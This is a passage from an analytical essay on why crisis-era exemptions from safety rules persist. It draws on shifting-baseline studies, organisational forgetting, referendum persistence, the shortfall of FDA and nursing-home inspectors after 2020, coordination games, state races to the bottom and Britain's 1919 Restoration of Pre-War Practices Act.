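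In an invented example, a fish stock shrinks by 2% a year and each generation of scientists works for 30 years. Each generation sees the stock fall by 45% over a career. By the time the third generation retires, the stock has fallen by 84%, but these scientists have seen only a 45% fall. If they try to restore the stock they remember from their first year at work, they will aim for 30% of its original size.

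In an early test of the idea, researchers surveyed 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had fallen steeply over 60 years. Compared with the young fishers, the old ones named five times as many species and four times as many fishing sites that had once been plentiful but were now depleted. On their best day, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper as young fishers had on theirs. Few of the young fishers realized that large fish had ever been common, although people who had caught them were still alive.

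Older fishers have had more days to make a record catch, though, and people may exaggerate the catches of their youth. Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, asked 330 people how the numbers of ten British bird species had changed and compared the answers with long-term monitoring data, which do not depend on memory. Older people's views of the past agreed better with the data. They were also more likely to see a need to conserve three declining species, which suggests that a lost baseline can weaken support for action.

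The pattern is common. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies from 30 countries, with 77 measures of how people of different ages saw their environment. Thirteen measures gave unclear or conflicting results. In 55 of the other 64 (86%), older people had the higher baseline, meaning that they remembered a healthier environment or saw more change. The share was highest for fish and other natural resources (22 of 23). Publication bias may explain part of that high share, because fisheries researchers who looked for an age difference and found none may not have published.

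Soga and Gaston counted only the direction of each result, ignoring its size and uncertainty. None of the studies followed the same people over time, so some of the differences between generations may reflect how each grew up rather than a baseline that is still shifting. About 80% of the measures came from people such as farmers and fishers, and few came from policymakers.

Professionals may be less prone to the problem. Three of the researchers behind the bird survey later interviewed 44 people who managed, monitored or set targets for birds in England, some of them volunteers. More and less experienced interviewees did not differ significantly in their estimates of the current and highest past numbers of six species, or in how many birds they thought there should be. The researchers concluded that any difference a larger sample might reveal would be too small to matter much in practice.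 This may be because bird managers can look up old counts.

None of this research concerned safety rules, which differ from fish stocks in being written down. An agency with the old rule and its reasons on file may be about as well protected as the bird managers. But a new nurse aide is more likely to learn the job from colleagues than from the file. If a fifth of a nursing home's staff leave each year, and newcomers are as likely to leave as anyone else, about half of the staff at the end of a three-year waiver will never have worked there under the old rule. After ten years, the share will be nearly 90%.

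A baseline can also shift without any turnover, as it did when NASA's reviewers compared new O-ring damage with damage they had already accepted.

### How long organisations and communities remember

A written record helps only if people consult it. Trevor Kletz, who spent 38 years at the chemical company ICI as a production manager and safety adviser, thought that they mostly don't. In *Lessons from Disaster* (Kletz, 1993), he argued that industrial accidents happen because companies fail to use what they already know. According to Kletz, similar accidents recur in the same company every ten years or so, because the people who learned from the last one have moved to other jobs and taken their knowledge with them. He supported this with many case histories, but the ten-year interval is his estimate, not a measured rate.

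Mellin and Bond added in *Learning Lessons from Accidents* that early retirement makes the loss worse. They wanted companies to use databases of past accidents but were not certain that engineers would consult them, and people have little reason to look up a danger they have never heard of. Someone designing a distillation column for ethylene oxide, for instance, might not know of nine earlier explosions in such columns. They therefore proposed that design software should underline the risky combination in red, as a word processor marks a misspelt word.

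An engineer who follows a safety rule benefits from the lesson of an old accident without having heard of the accident. When an exemption suspends the rule, the company again depends on people who remember why the rule existed. If the accident happened 40 years earlier, most of those people will have retired before the emergency began.

Memory should last longer in a village than in a company, since people tend to change jobs more often than they move away. Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, estimated how long communities remember a flood by looking at where people built. They collected the founding dates of 1,293 Czech towns and villages and calculated how high each stood above the nearest river or stream. They compared settlements founded shortly before and after seven extreme floods between 1118 and 1845.

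In the 25 years after a flood, people founded new settlements on higher ground than in the 25 years before it. In the next 25 years, they again built about as low as before the flood. The third and fourth generations showed no further trend. Fanta and colleagues concluded that the memory of a flood depends on living witnesses and that chronicles had little effect on what people did.

The settlers seem to have stayed cautious for about 25 years after a flood, but they may have remembered the danger for longer. They needed water every day, whereas a flood on this scale came only once in several generations, so some of them may have known the risk and accepted it. Safe land also became scarcer as the population grew. Fanta and colleagues used floods on the Vltava, but new settlements moved uphill even more outside that river's basin than inside it. The researchers explain this by pointing out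 that many of the same floods hit other rivers, but if so, the study has no large flood-free area for comparison.

Most crisis exemptions have existed for much less time than the Czech villages took to forget, so forgetting that slow could not explain why a waiver outlives a three-year pandemic. Forgetting over Kletz's ten years, or high staff turnover, might explain it.

Companies can also forget a lesson while the people who learned it are still there. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, argued that firms move back and forth between safety and other goals, such as efficiency and innovation, and that a serious error pushes them towards safety. They studied 146 drug companies between 1997 and 2004, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don’t some organizations learn?*. After a serious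 drug error, companies ran more extensive clinical trials and published more of the results, but their focus on safety later weakened. Polidoro attributed this partly to a false sense of security after a period without a similar failure, and partly to new products and cost cuts that came to seem more urgent. Pressure on the companies had also eased as the press and the public turned to other things.

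### Close referendums since 1900

Public attention is harder to observe than its effects on the law, which can be traced through votes and statutes. For his doctoral research at Stanford, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected more than 800 US state policies that had been the subject of close referendums since 1900, and asked whether the result of the vote still affected the law decades later.

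Freitas-Groff compared policies that narrowly passed with policies that narrowly failed, using only votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, which was usually 50%. Counting how many of the policies that passed are still in force would not show how much the first vote mattered. Some last because people still want them, and those people might have adopted them later if the first vote had failed.

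A proposal that gets 50.5% of the vote has almost the same public support as one that gets 49.5%, and rain on polling day might decide which passes. If the first kind is much more likely to be law many years later, the most likely reason is that it passed. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. They plot the chance that a policy is in force against its share of the vote and measure how far that chance jumps at the threshold for passing.

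After 100 years, just under 80% of the narrowly passed policies were in force, compared with just under 40% of the narrowly failed ones. Many of the failed proposals became law within the first few years or decades, but few did after that. According to the paper's abstract, which appears in *Persistence in policy*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, passing made a policy more than 40 percentage points more likely to be in force after 20, 40 and even 100 years. If the gap stayed that wide throughout the century, a narrow win gave a policy at least 40 extra years in force on average. Charities estimating the value of such campaigns had typically assumed about five years.

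Almost 40% of the failed proposals were law a century later, so about half of the passed policies that survived would probably have been law by then even if they had failed at first. The same could be true of crisis exemptions, in which case a count of those still in force would overstate how many exist because of the crisis.

Freitas-Groff found a similar pattern in smaller samples of congressional legislation and of referendums in other countries.

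### Why he points to attention

Freitas-Groff found no difference in persistence between policies with large and small effects, which suggests that policies don't last simply because they are too trivial for anyone to change. The result held whether he used his own ratings or official forecasts of each policy's effect on public budgets. The effect of passing a policy grew when he left out policies that had arguably become obsolete, and it was much the same across topics and political leanings.

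Zach Freitas-Groff attributes the persistence to a fall in salience, the amount of attention a policy gets. *Zach Freitas-Groff*, a profile by the Stanford research institute IRISS, describes his model as one of "time-varying political interest". A proposal tends to reach the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Interest then usually falls back to its ordinary level, whichever side won, so the losing side rarely gets another vote, even if public opinion has turned in its favour.

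Suppose, again with invented numbers, that voters are evenly split on a policy and would reverse it in half of all new votes. If the policy gets enough attention for a new vote in 20% of years, it has a 10% chance of being reversed each year and a 0.5% chance of lasting 50 years. If it gets enough attention in only 2% of years, the yearly chance of reversal falls to 1%, and the chance of lasting 50 years rises to 61%. Voters are equally divided in both cases, so the policy is more likely to survive in the second only because it gets less attention, and it can survive without anyone defending it.

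Some of Freitas-Groff's evidence supports this directly. Policies were less likely to last if the issue had received more news coverage before the election cycle or if more people were directly affected, both signs that interest would stay high after the vote. But he does not describe the difference as dramatic, so the argument also rests on ruling out other explanations. He found no evidence that people changed their minds in response to a policy, or that policies created their own support over time.

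### What follows for lobbying and investment

Any explanation in which an exemption lasts because it creates new defenders must account for that last result. One such explanation, Coate and Morris's, predicts that policies last longer where firms have more money at stake, but Freitas-Groff found that policies with large effects on public budgets lasted no longer than others. His result also counts against Higgs's view that crises have lasting effects mainly because they change the public's political outlook, although Higgs was writing about national emergencies rather than single state laws.

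The evidence against investment as an explanation is weaker than it may look. A policy's effect on a state budget is a poor measure of what firms have spent to take advantage of it. In Coate and Morris's model, the firm has to persuade a policy-maker, not the public, so it could protect a policy that never became more popular. Referendums also cover matters such as voting rules, in which firms have little to invest. Freitas-Groff's results therefore suggest that a policy can last for decades without new investment to protect it. They don't rule out that investment matters in cases such as the old coal plants, whose owners spent heavily to keep them running.

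The gap between passed and failed policies shrinks more slowly after the first few decades. We would expect this slowdown if firms gradually built around the policies that passed, but also if the least stable policies disappeared first, so the timing doesn't show which explanation is right either.

The finding about news coverage also fits both explanations, fading attention and lobbying. Lobbyists do best when few other people are following an issue, because a politician who helps them then risks fewer votes. So lobbying should protect a policy better once newspapers stop covering it. In the invented example of the 20 plants and their 50 million customers, customers might briefly demand the old rule after a food poisoning scandal, but a year later perhaps only the plants would still be writing to the regulator.

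Exemptions that nobody has a financial reason to defend would be a better test. If lobbying or investment keeps exemptions in place, these should disappear fairly quickly. If inattention is enough to keep them in place, they should last about as long as the others, provided they have no expiry date.

### From referendums to emergency waivers

An expiry date reverses the effect of inattention, because a temporary waiver lapses if everyone loses interest in it. Expiry dates can therefore help test whether inattention explains why exemptions persist. Freitas-Groff's figures apply best to exemptions that agencies have written into permanent rules or that never had an end date, and they cannot be used to estimate how often a temporary waiver will last.

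Even an open-ended waiver is usually easier to end than a law that voters have approved. When CMS restored rules for nursing homes in 2022, it had to give notice but did not need a new vote. A few officials with the right information can be enough to end a waiver, so the public's loss of interest matters less.

Other differences, however, suggest that emergency waivers may persist even more than the policies in the main study. Those policies had all been on a ballot, so they had public attention at least once, while most emergency waivers never get any. Few voters are likely to have heard that dialysis clinics were allowed to postpone maintenance of their machines, and Freitas-Groff found more persistence where there was less attention. He also cites research showing that presidents' executive orders, which can take effect without a vote in Congress, are repealed at an even lower rate than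 the policies he studied. That research doesn't show how many of the orders a later president would have issued anyway.

Freitas-Groff's method also works only for close votes. He found similar results in states that require more than a simple majority and in legislation, so the pattern is probably not limited to evenly divided electorates. But an agency that grants an emergency waiver may face almost no opposition, in which case no similar waiver that was narrowly rejected exists for comparison.

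Compromise makes persistence harder to measure. Freitas-Groff counted a policy as in force if some version of it was. He found that proposals that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, and he found something similar for taxes. He guessed that federal regulations would follow roughly the same pattern as referendums, but with a greater chance of ending in a weaker version. Many safety rules set a number, which leaves room for this kind of compromise. If a regulator replaced a temporary limit of 175 birds a minute with a permanent one of 160, the waiver would be over, but plants would still be running faster than the old limit of 140. Anyone hired after that would probably think 160 was the normal speed.

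## Inspection capacity lost while the rules were suspended

A rule can return on time, and everyone may remember what it requires, but the agency may no longer have enough inspectors to check compliance. The exemption then persists in practice after it has ended in law. This can happen even if the agency, Congress and most of the firms would prefer normal inspections.

An agency can lose inspection capacity when it stops inspecting because travel is dangerous or firms are overwhelmed. Experienced inspectors leave, either during the pause or when they would have to start traveling again. Their replacements need years of training from the experienced inspectors who remain, which takes those inspectors away from inspecting while overdue inspections pile up. An expiry date on the exemption doesn't prevent this, because it restores the rule without replacing the inspectors who left. Any small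 group of specialists could shrink in this way, including outside evaluators of AI systems.

The loss of capacity can be larger than the share of posts left empty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 inspectors each complete 10 inspections a year. Twenty leave, and the agency immediately hires 20 recruits, who cannot yet inspect alone and who each take up a quarter of an experienced colleague's time. The 80 who stayed could complete 800 inspections, but they complete 50 fewer because they are training recruits. The agency's total therefore falls by a quarter, from 1,000 to 750, even though every post is filled.

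A pause alone creates only a temporary backlog. If every factory is due for a visit once a year and the agency has just enough inspectors, a five-month pause makes each factory's next visit five months late. A year after the restart, no factory is overdue. But if the agency restarts with a fifth less capacity, it needs 15 months to visit every factory, and a fifth of them will be overdue at any time until it rebuilds its staff. A backlog that outlasts one full round of inspections is therefore a sign of lost capacity or extra work, not just the pause.

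### Drug factories after March 2020

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects factories that make medicines for the American market, more than half of which are abroad. In March 2020 it stopped all inspections except those it considered critical, though manufacturers still had to follow the production rules. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2022) reports that FDA carried out three foreign inspections between March and October 1, 2020, compared with more than 600 over the same months in each of the two previous years.

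FDA returned to normal domestic inspections in July 2021 and began to do the same abroad in March 2022. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) counted the inspections in each fiscal year, which starts in October:

| Fiscal year | Foreign | Domestic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 977 | 694 | 1,671 |
| 2020 | 374 | 376 | 750 |
| 2021 | 59 | 306 | 365 |
| 2022 | 276 | 487 | 763 |
| 2023 | 621 | 444 | 1,065 |

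In fiscal 2023, after the pause ended, the total number of inspections was still 36% below its 2019 level. FDA officials attributed this partly to a shortage of investigators, the agency's term for inspectors. Most investigators belong to a general pool of about 230 posts, where the vacancy rate rose from 9% in November 2021 to 16% in June 2024. Over roughly the same period, FDA hired 105 people into the pool and lost 105. A recruit typically needs two to three years of experience before inspecting a foreign factory alone, and 36% of the investigators in the pool lacked that experience in June 2024.

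Officials named travel as the main reason people left, followed by pay. They also mentioned poor training, heavy workloads and the strain on family life. Investigators spend between a quarter and three-quarters of their time travelling. One left home on a Thursday and spent 41 hours in transit to reach a Monday inspection in China, and another described being assaulted on a foreign trip. Most who left the pool took other jobs within FDA. At least 42% of those who moved to another FDA centre did so for the same salary, so higher pay was not always the reason.

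FDA raised pay and expanded training, but it had no plan to reduce travel or workloads, because that would have meant fewer inspections in the short run. GAO answered that the loss of experienced investigators was already reducing inspections. A shortage can sustain itself this way, because it overworks the remaining staff and drives more of them to leave.

The pause also increased the number of factories that FDA had never inspected or had not inspected in five years. Visiting them took time that FDA would otherwise have spent on the factories its risk model ranked as most dangerous. The share of routine inspections planned for higher-risk factories did not rise again until fiscal 2024, when FDA planned shorter visits to some low-risk ones.

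It is hard to tell whether manufacturers became less careful while FDA was doing fewer inspections. FDA found problems serious enough for regulatory action in 30% of inspections in fiscal 2021, up from 13% in 2019. But it was then concentrating on factories it already had reason to suspect, and the number of such findings did not rise.

### How much of the shortfall the pause caused

The FDA made progress in filling vacancies between December 2019 and November 2021, when most foreign inspections were still on hold, and vacancies rose after inspections resumed. This timing does not fit the simplest version of the argument, in which inspectors leave because they have nothing to do.

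The shortage also predated the pandemic. Foreign inspections fell between fiscal 2016 and 2018, and in December 2019 GAO named vacancies as one cause of falling inspection numbers. GAO's *FDA's Oversight Responsibilities* shows that the agency's total funding was about the same in 2024 as in 2019 after inflation, while staffing for human drugs grew by 18%. A general budget cut therefore does not explain why FDA later could not keep its inspectors.

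Vacancies alone cannot explain the 36% fall in inspections, since even in June 2024 the general pool of investigators was only 16% below full strength. Inexperience probably explains part of the rest, and changes in how FDA works explain some too. In fiscal 2023 FDA accepted almost 200 European inspection reports in place of its own visits. That was about 100 more than in 2019, or roughly a sixth of the 606 missing inspections. In a trial of unannounced inspections in India and China, FDA also sent two investigators to factories that one would usually have visited alone.

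The evidence suggests that the pause still worsened a shortage FDA already had, though it gives little reason to think FDA would have been fully staffed without the pause. Anyone hired in 2020 or 2021 had few inspections to learn from, especially abroad. The pandemic also made remote work common, so investigators tired of travelling had more alternatives. GAO did not estimate how many fewer inspections FDA did as a result.

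### Staff cuts and recovery since 2025

In April 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services laid off more than 3,500 FDA employees. It spared the inspectors, but a veteran drug inspector told ProPublica that nearly 70 people who arranged travel, budgets and translators had lost their jobs and that only about a third had returned. Inspectors said the work had slowed, which the department denied.

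FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* counts 1,248 routine and for-cause drug inspections in fiscal 2025, up from 972 the year before, so the published totals do not show a collapse. Nearly all the growth was in the United States, as foreign inspections rose only from 540 to 546. Some of the growth may come from a change in what FDA counted, because the 2025 report was the first to include about 1,700 medical gas factories. The totals also leave out pre-approval inspections, which GAO had included, so they cannot show how close FDA is to its 2019 level.

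In March 2026 an FDA official said the agency had just over 200 drug investigators and expected to add perhaps 45 over the next year or so. She also said FDA had been unable to make routine visits to factories every two years (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA official*). The same month, FDA told GAO it was looking for ways to lighten investigators' workloads, but GAO still listed its 2024 recommendation as open.

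Food inspections show that an agency can lose capacity without suspending anything. After the 2025 cuts, 65% of the staff in the FDA divisions that coordinated travel and budgets had left or been fired. ProPublica found that foreign food inspections were on course for their lowest level since 2011, excluding the pandemic years.

### Nursing homes without inspections

Nursing homes are a larger test case because every state stopped routine inspections at about the same time. States inspect the homes on behalf of CMS and must visit each one at least every 15 months. CMS suspended these inspections in March 2020 and replaced them with narrower infection-control checks. In August it let states resume routine inspections as soon as they had the staff and protective equipment.

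The HHS Office of Inspector General's *States' Backlogs of Standard Surveys of Nursing Homes Grew Substantially* (2021) reports that the share of nursing homes that had gone at least 16 months without a full inspection rose from 8% in June 2020 to 71%, or 10,913 homes, by the end of May 2021. The May 2021 share ranged from 22% in New Mexico to 96% in Connecticut.

The five-month suspension accounts for less than half of that backlog. If states had returned to a 15-month cycle in mid-August 2020 and started with the homes that had waited longest, only about a quarter of homes would have been overdue by the following May. The rest of the backlog built up after CMS lifted the suspension. The pandemic, which was at its height that winter, caused some of that delay, so not all of it reflects a loss of inspectors.

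That excuse had weakened by August 2022, two years after the restart, when the Senate Aging Committee (2022) reported that 4,500 homes, or 30%, were overdue for a routine inspection. CMS had restored many of its waived nursing home rules only two or three months earlier. Many homes were therefore subject to the old rules again, but no inspector had made a routine visit to check that they were complying.

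A later committee investigation found that in nine states, at least half of the inspector posts were vacant. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nursing home inspection staff troubles increasing*, the vacancy rate was 83% in Kentucky and 80% in Alabama, and states said the main reason was that they couldn't offer competitive pay.

As with drugs, inspection was already weak before the suspension. McKnight's, a trade publication, reported that more than half of the states had repeatedly missed federal inspection requirements in the four years to 2018. Inspections prompted by complaints had risen from 47,000 in 2011 to 71,000 in 2018, leaving less time for routine ones. But a jump from 8% to 71% in a year is much too large to be the continuation of an earlier trend. The suspension and the pandemic together created most of the backlog, and differences in staffing probably help explain why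 some states took so much longer than others to clear it.

Most states have now recovered. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found in *A Closer Look at Deficiencies in Nursing Homes* (2026) that 87% of homes had received a routine inspection in the previous 15 months. Another 10% had their last one between January 2024 and February 2025, and 3% had waited longer.

Virginia is an exception. Dovel's *Nursing Home Oversight Plan*, by the director of the state's inspection office, lists 170 of 291 homes as overdue for inspection in July 2026, down from about 214 in January. State inspectors were completing about 13 routine inspections a month, a pace at which they would need 22 months to visit every home. The state works to a limit of roughly 16 months, so they could never clear the backlog on their own. A contractor was due to add five or six inspections a month, which would shorten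 the cycle to about 16 months.

The same experienced inspectors in Virginia also handle complaints, make repeat visits and train recruits. Training is faster than at FDA, at least for the first group. Seven people hired in October 2025 all passed their certification exam the following April. If that speed is typical, it may be one reason most states have caught up. Virginia hopes to have 90% of its homes back on schedule by the end of 2027, more than seven years after CMS lifted the suspension.

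### Substitutes that outlasted the pause

Agencies that cannot inspect look for other ways to check, and may keep using them after the crisis. Some of these substitutes are much weaker than inspections. According to PALTmed, a professional association for long-term care, state checks between late March and May 2020 found violations at only 3% of the nursing homes visited, partly because inspectors had less time and a narrower task. Someone unaware of this might have thought the low figure meant the homes were doing well.

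FDA's reliance on European inspectors is more plausibly an improvement. Congress authorised agreements for this in 2012, and FDA had been using European reports since 2017, so the pandemic expanded an existing practice. FDA accepts reports only from regulators it has judged capable of meeting US requirements. The reports let FDA skip factories that a competent inspector has just visited and spend the time on riskier ones.

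The number of partner inspections is hard to track because FDA's published counts differ. Its quality report gives 61 for fiscal 2025, while GMP Publishing's *FDA* reports a record 198 for the year before. FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments*, which also covers animal drugs and biological products, gives 393 for 2025.

FDA still allows one part of the expansion but rarely uses it. In March 2020 it also began to accept European regulators' reports on factories they had inspected outside Europe, for example in India. It used about 30 of these reports in fiscal 2021 but fewer than five in 2023, because European inspectors were travelling less too.

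FDA now regularly requests company records. Before the pandemic, it had reviewed records in place of a visit for only 10 factories, in places with travel warnings, but in fiscal 2021 it did so nearly 600 times. It now uses the records mainly to support decisions on new drugs, to decide which factories need a visit and to investigate possible violations. After cough syrups and other liquid medicines contaminated with toxic solvents were linked to more than 300 deaths abroad, FDA sent about 170 requests to find out whether manufacturers were testing for the solvents. It could not have visited that many factories quickly even with a full staff.

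A records review is a poor replacement for a routine inspection. Excluding travel, it takes investigators about as long, and it does not let them examine everything they could see on site. Live video also limits what investigators can see, because the company decides where to point the camera, and FDA cannot require the company to take part. All ten current and former investigators GAO interviewed preferred to inspect in person except in limited circumstances.

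Even a good substitute can make the staff shortage worse. Because FDA now needs fewer visits to Europe, a larger share of its investigators' foreign trips are to India and China. These trips are longer and harder, and officials had already identified travel as the main reason investigators leave.

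## The cost of being first to restore a standard

FDA and the state nursing home inspectors were checking rules that a single authority could restore for everyone. Where no such authority exists, each firm or state must decide for itself whether to return to the old standard. The first to return bears the cost while its rivals avoid it, so all of them may wait, even if each would accept the standard provided the others did too.

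### Two firms that would both rather go back

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two rival chemical firms stopped following a safety standard during an emergency that is now over. Without safety costs or accidents, each would earn $10 million a year. Following the standard costs a firm $4 million a year. Each firm that ignores it reduces both firms' profits by $3 million a year, because an accident at either one drives customers away from the whole industry. The table gives firm A's yearly profit first and firm B's second, in millions of dollars.

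| | B restores | B stays relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| A restores | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| A stays relaxed | 7, 3 | 4, 4 |

Both firms would be better off if both restored the standard, since each would earn 6 instead of 4. But restoring it costs a firm 4 and saves each firm 3, so A earns 1 more by keeping the relaxed standard, whatever B does. A earns 7 instead of 6 if B restores, and 4 instead of 3 if B doesn't. B is in the same position, so neither restores. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

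Now suppose insurers offer each firm a discount worth 2 a year, but only once both follow the standard. One cell of the table changes:

| | B restores | B stays relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| A restores | 8, 8 | 3, 7 |
| A stays relaxed | 7, 3 | 4, 4 |

A now does better to restore if it is sure that B will, but still does better to wait if it expects B to wait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* calls this kind of game a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either could catch a hare alone. It is also called an assurance game, because each player lacks only assurance about the other. With these numbers, A should restore only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do so.

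In the assurance game, each firm may need only a common date and a way to check that the other has met it. Once both have restored the standard, neither gains by dropping it again. In the prisoner's dilemma, a common date achieves nothing by itself, because each firm earns more by breaking the agreement while the other keeps it. Something has to change the payoffs, such as a fine of more than 1 for staying relaxed. Firms that expect to deal with each other indefinitely may also keep an agreement by threatening to retaliate, though antitrust law can restrict what rivals, including AI developers, may agree to.

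A government that mistakes a prisoner's dilemma for an assurance game can waste its money. Suppose it promises 1.5 to any firm that restores the standard when the other does not. In the assurance game, both firms then restore it, and the government never has to pay. In the prisoner's dilemma, one firm restores it and collects the money every year, while the other keeps the relaxed standard and earns 7.

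It can be hard to tell whether people need only assurance that others will follow a standard, or a rule with a penalty. The economist Thomas Schelling gave an example in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). After a stick badly injured the head of Teddy Green, a Boston ice hockey player, most professionals still played without helmets. One player told Newsweek, "If the league made us do it, though, we'd all wear them". Some players feared ridicule, which would presumably stop once everyone wore a helmet, so they needed only assurance that others would wear one. Others thought a helmet made them play worse. They would have been tempted to take it off even if everyone else kept theirs on, so they needed a rule with a penalty.

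With more than two firms, an agreement among only some of them can leave its members better off. Schelling asked how large a group must be for its members to gain by restraining themselves while everyone else carries on as before. Suppose there are ten firms, and each one that restores the standard pays 4 and saves every firm 1, itself included. If five restore it, each of the five gains 1. The other five gain 5 each without doing anything, which the first five may resent, but the first five are still better off than if no firm had restored it. If only four restore it, they break even. Sometimes no group is large enough. Schelling pointed out that if enough ships hunt whales without limit, the remaining whalers cannot gain by holding back, even if they all agree to.

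### When one authority can act for everyone

A national regulator that ends a waiver for a whole industry on one date removes the problem of going first among domestic firms. No nursing home had to be the first to bring back fire drills in 2022, because CMS restored the requirement for all of them. If such a waiver persists, there must be another reason, such as the regulator's own reluctance or lobbying by the exempted firms.

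Firms that fear only being the first to restore a standard should welcome a rule that binds all of them, whereas firms that lobby to keep an exemption should oppose it. The US chicken industry asked for a higher speed limit for every plant, so its companies were evidently not waiting for a rule to slow them all down.

Foreign rivals remain a problem because a national regulator may have no power over them. The size of the problem depends on what the rule covers. A limit on the speed of American slaughter lines does not slow a plant in Brazil. But the FDA's production rules apply to any factory that makes medicines for the American market, so restoring them need not put American factories at a disadvantage at home. American factories could still lose sales in countries with looser rules.

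### Races to the bottom between US states

In the United States, the federal government sets many pollution rules but leaves much of the enforcement to the states, which compete for investment. If they compete by going easy on polluters, they may end up in a "race to the bottom", in which they all enforce the rules less than they would like.

In such a race, a state that is stricter than its competitors should loosen its standards, while one that is already more lenient should feel no pressure to tighten them. Evidence that states react to each other is not enough to establish this pattern, because they might be copying good ideas.

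In *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, Woods (2006) compared each state's enforcement of surface-mining rules with that of its regional competitors over time. States adjusted their enforcement when they were stricter than their competitors, but being less strict had no significant effect. If a state restores a standard alone, its neighbours are therefore unlikely to follow, and it will be under pressure to loosen the standard again.

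In *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, Konisky (2007) studied how states enforced federal air, water and hazardous waste rules between 1985 and 2000. He found that states clearly responded to the states they competed with for investment, though not in the lopsided way the theory predicts. In related work, he found that some states weakened their enforcement in response to competition while others strengthened it.

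In *Assessing U.S. State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition* (2009), Konisky also tested whether the states most vulnerable to competition behaved differently. He built an index of vulnerability from each state's economic growth, unemployment, manufacturing growth and manufacturing employment. More vulnerable states were generally no more likely to race to the bottom, though he found modest evidence that states with smaller economies responded more to their competitors.

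Konisky and Woods later examined a longer record together in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, which covers 35 years of state enforcement of surface-mining and air pollution rules. They found robust evidence of the lopsided pattern, and in mining the pattern was stronger under Republican presidents. This is the best evidence for a race to the bottom, partly because Konisky had earlier found none in air pollution. The joint study did not cover water or hazardous waste, so his negative result for those two areas still stands.

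Competition can affect the law as well as its enforcement. Many states have passed "No More Stringent" laws, which are meant to stop their environmental agencies from setting stricter pollution limits than federal law requires. Woods (2021) compared when states adopted these laws and how broad they were, and concluded in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?* that economic competition between states drove their spread. If the federal government relaxed a limit during an emergency, an agency in one of these states might be unable to keep the old limit.

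None of these studies covered crisis exemptions. They also don't show that states would prefer to be strict together, the preference that makes the first table a dilemma. In *Regulator Attitudes and the Environmental Race to the Bottom Argument*, a survey of state environmental managers, Konisky found that regulators were sensitive to how their decisions affected industry, but a regulator may care about local jobs without wishing that every state were stricter. The legal scholar Richard Revesz, a co-author of the work on old coal plants, argued in the 1990s that competition between states need not make standards too low. A state that attracts a factory also has to live with much of its pollution, so it has a reason to weigh the factory's benefits against that pollution. He added that if federal law stopped states from competing over pollution, they might compete by relaxing something else.

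Standards can also rise through competition. The legal scholar Peter Swire described local opposition to unwanted facilities as a race to the bottom in reverse. If every town fears becoming the place where its neighbours send their waste, none wants to be the first to loosen its rules.

A large market can also raise standards. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country, and carmakers met them to sell cars there. Other states could then adopt the same limits, and in 1990 Congress raised the national standards towards California's. Going first cost California's own industry little because the limits applied to every new car sold in the state, wherever it was made. A state that tightens its mining rules has no such protection, because the rules bind only its own mines.

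### Britain's legal duty to restore, 1919

The Restoration of Pre-War Practices Act 1919 imposed a duty on many British firms at once to restore workshop practices that they had dropped during the First World War. These included rules on who could work which machine, apprenticeship, limits on overtime, and agreements to employ only union members. The practices mainly protected the jobs, pay and bargaining power of skilled men rather than safety, though limits on overtime may have protected workers' health.

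In March 1915 the government needed more shells, and most of the large unions agreed to relax these practices during the war in return for a government promise that employers would restore them afterwards. A law passed that July required employers to record each departure from the old practices. Sir Robert Horne, the Minister of Labour, later found between 30,000 and 40,000 departures in the incomplete records, according to the parliamentary record, Hansard's *Restoration of Pre-War Practices (No. 3)*. Many involved women working machines that only men had worked before.

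One member of Parliament asked why the practices needed a law now, when they had existed without one before the war. Horne answered that the government had given a pledge and had no other way to compel employers to keep it. J. R. Clynes, a Labour member who had attended the 1915 talks as a union delegate, said the unions could not trust employers to restore the practices voluntarily.

The Act passed on August 15, 1919. It gave employers two months to restore the old practices, which they then had to keep for a year. The bill, as printed in Hansard (1919), also covered workplaces set up during the war, which had to adopt the practices of the most similar pre-war workplaces. Otherwise new firms could have undercut old ones. Employers who failed to comply faced a fine of £25 a day, though employers and unions could agree to modify the duty.

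The Act could not bind firms abroad. John Remer, an employer who supported the bill, called this the only "fly in the ointment" and wanted the government to protect British manufacturers. James Seddon, who had taken part in the 1915 agreement on the unions' side, feared that restoring the old practices in full would leave Britain far behind the United States and Japan. He supported the bill because the government had given its pledge, but hoped the law would soon be a dead letter.

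Employers seem to have restored many of the practices, but the Act may not have been the main reason. The historian G. D. H. Cole thought the unions' campaign during the war had persuaded employers to take the "line of least resistance" and let the old customs return. *Law as a Bargaining Weapon* (Rubin, 1989) cites a study of industry on the Clyde that counted only 25 complaints under the Act. So few complaints could mean most employers complied, or that unions relied on their own strength instead of the tribunals.

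Enforcement was weak where employers resisted. After an appeal in 1920, a tribunal fined one engineering firm £50, equal to two days at the maximum rate. A Glasgow box maker accused of keeping women in men's jobs won its case in February 1921. Ministry of Labour officials privately admitted that one Scottish appeal ruling did not fit the promises made to the unions. Austin Hopkinson, an employer and member of Parliament, recalled in a debate that a tribunal had fined him for breaking the Act and that "Naturally, I went on perpetrating the offence" (Hansard, 1942). In the same debate Ellis Smith, a Labour member, said that workers "got few benefits from that Act" and objected that an employer could earn back a £25 fine many times over. A fine that small would barely change the payoffs in the first table.

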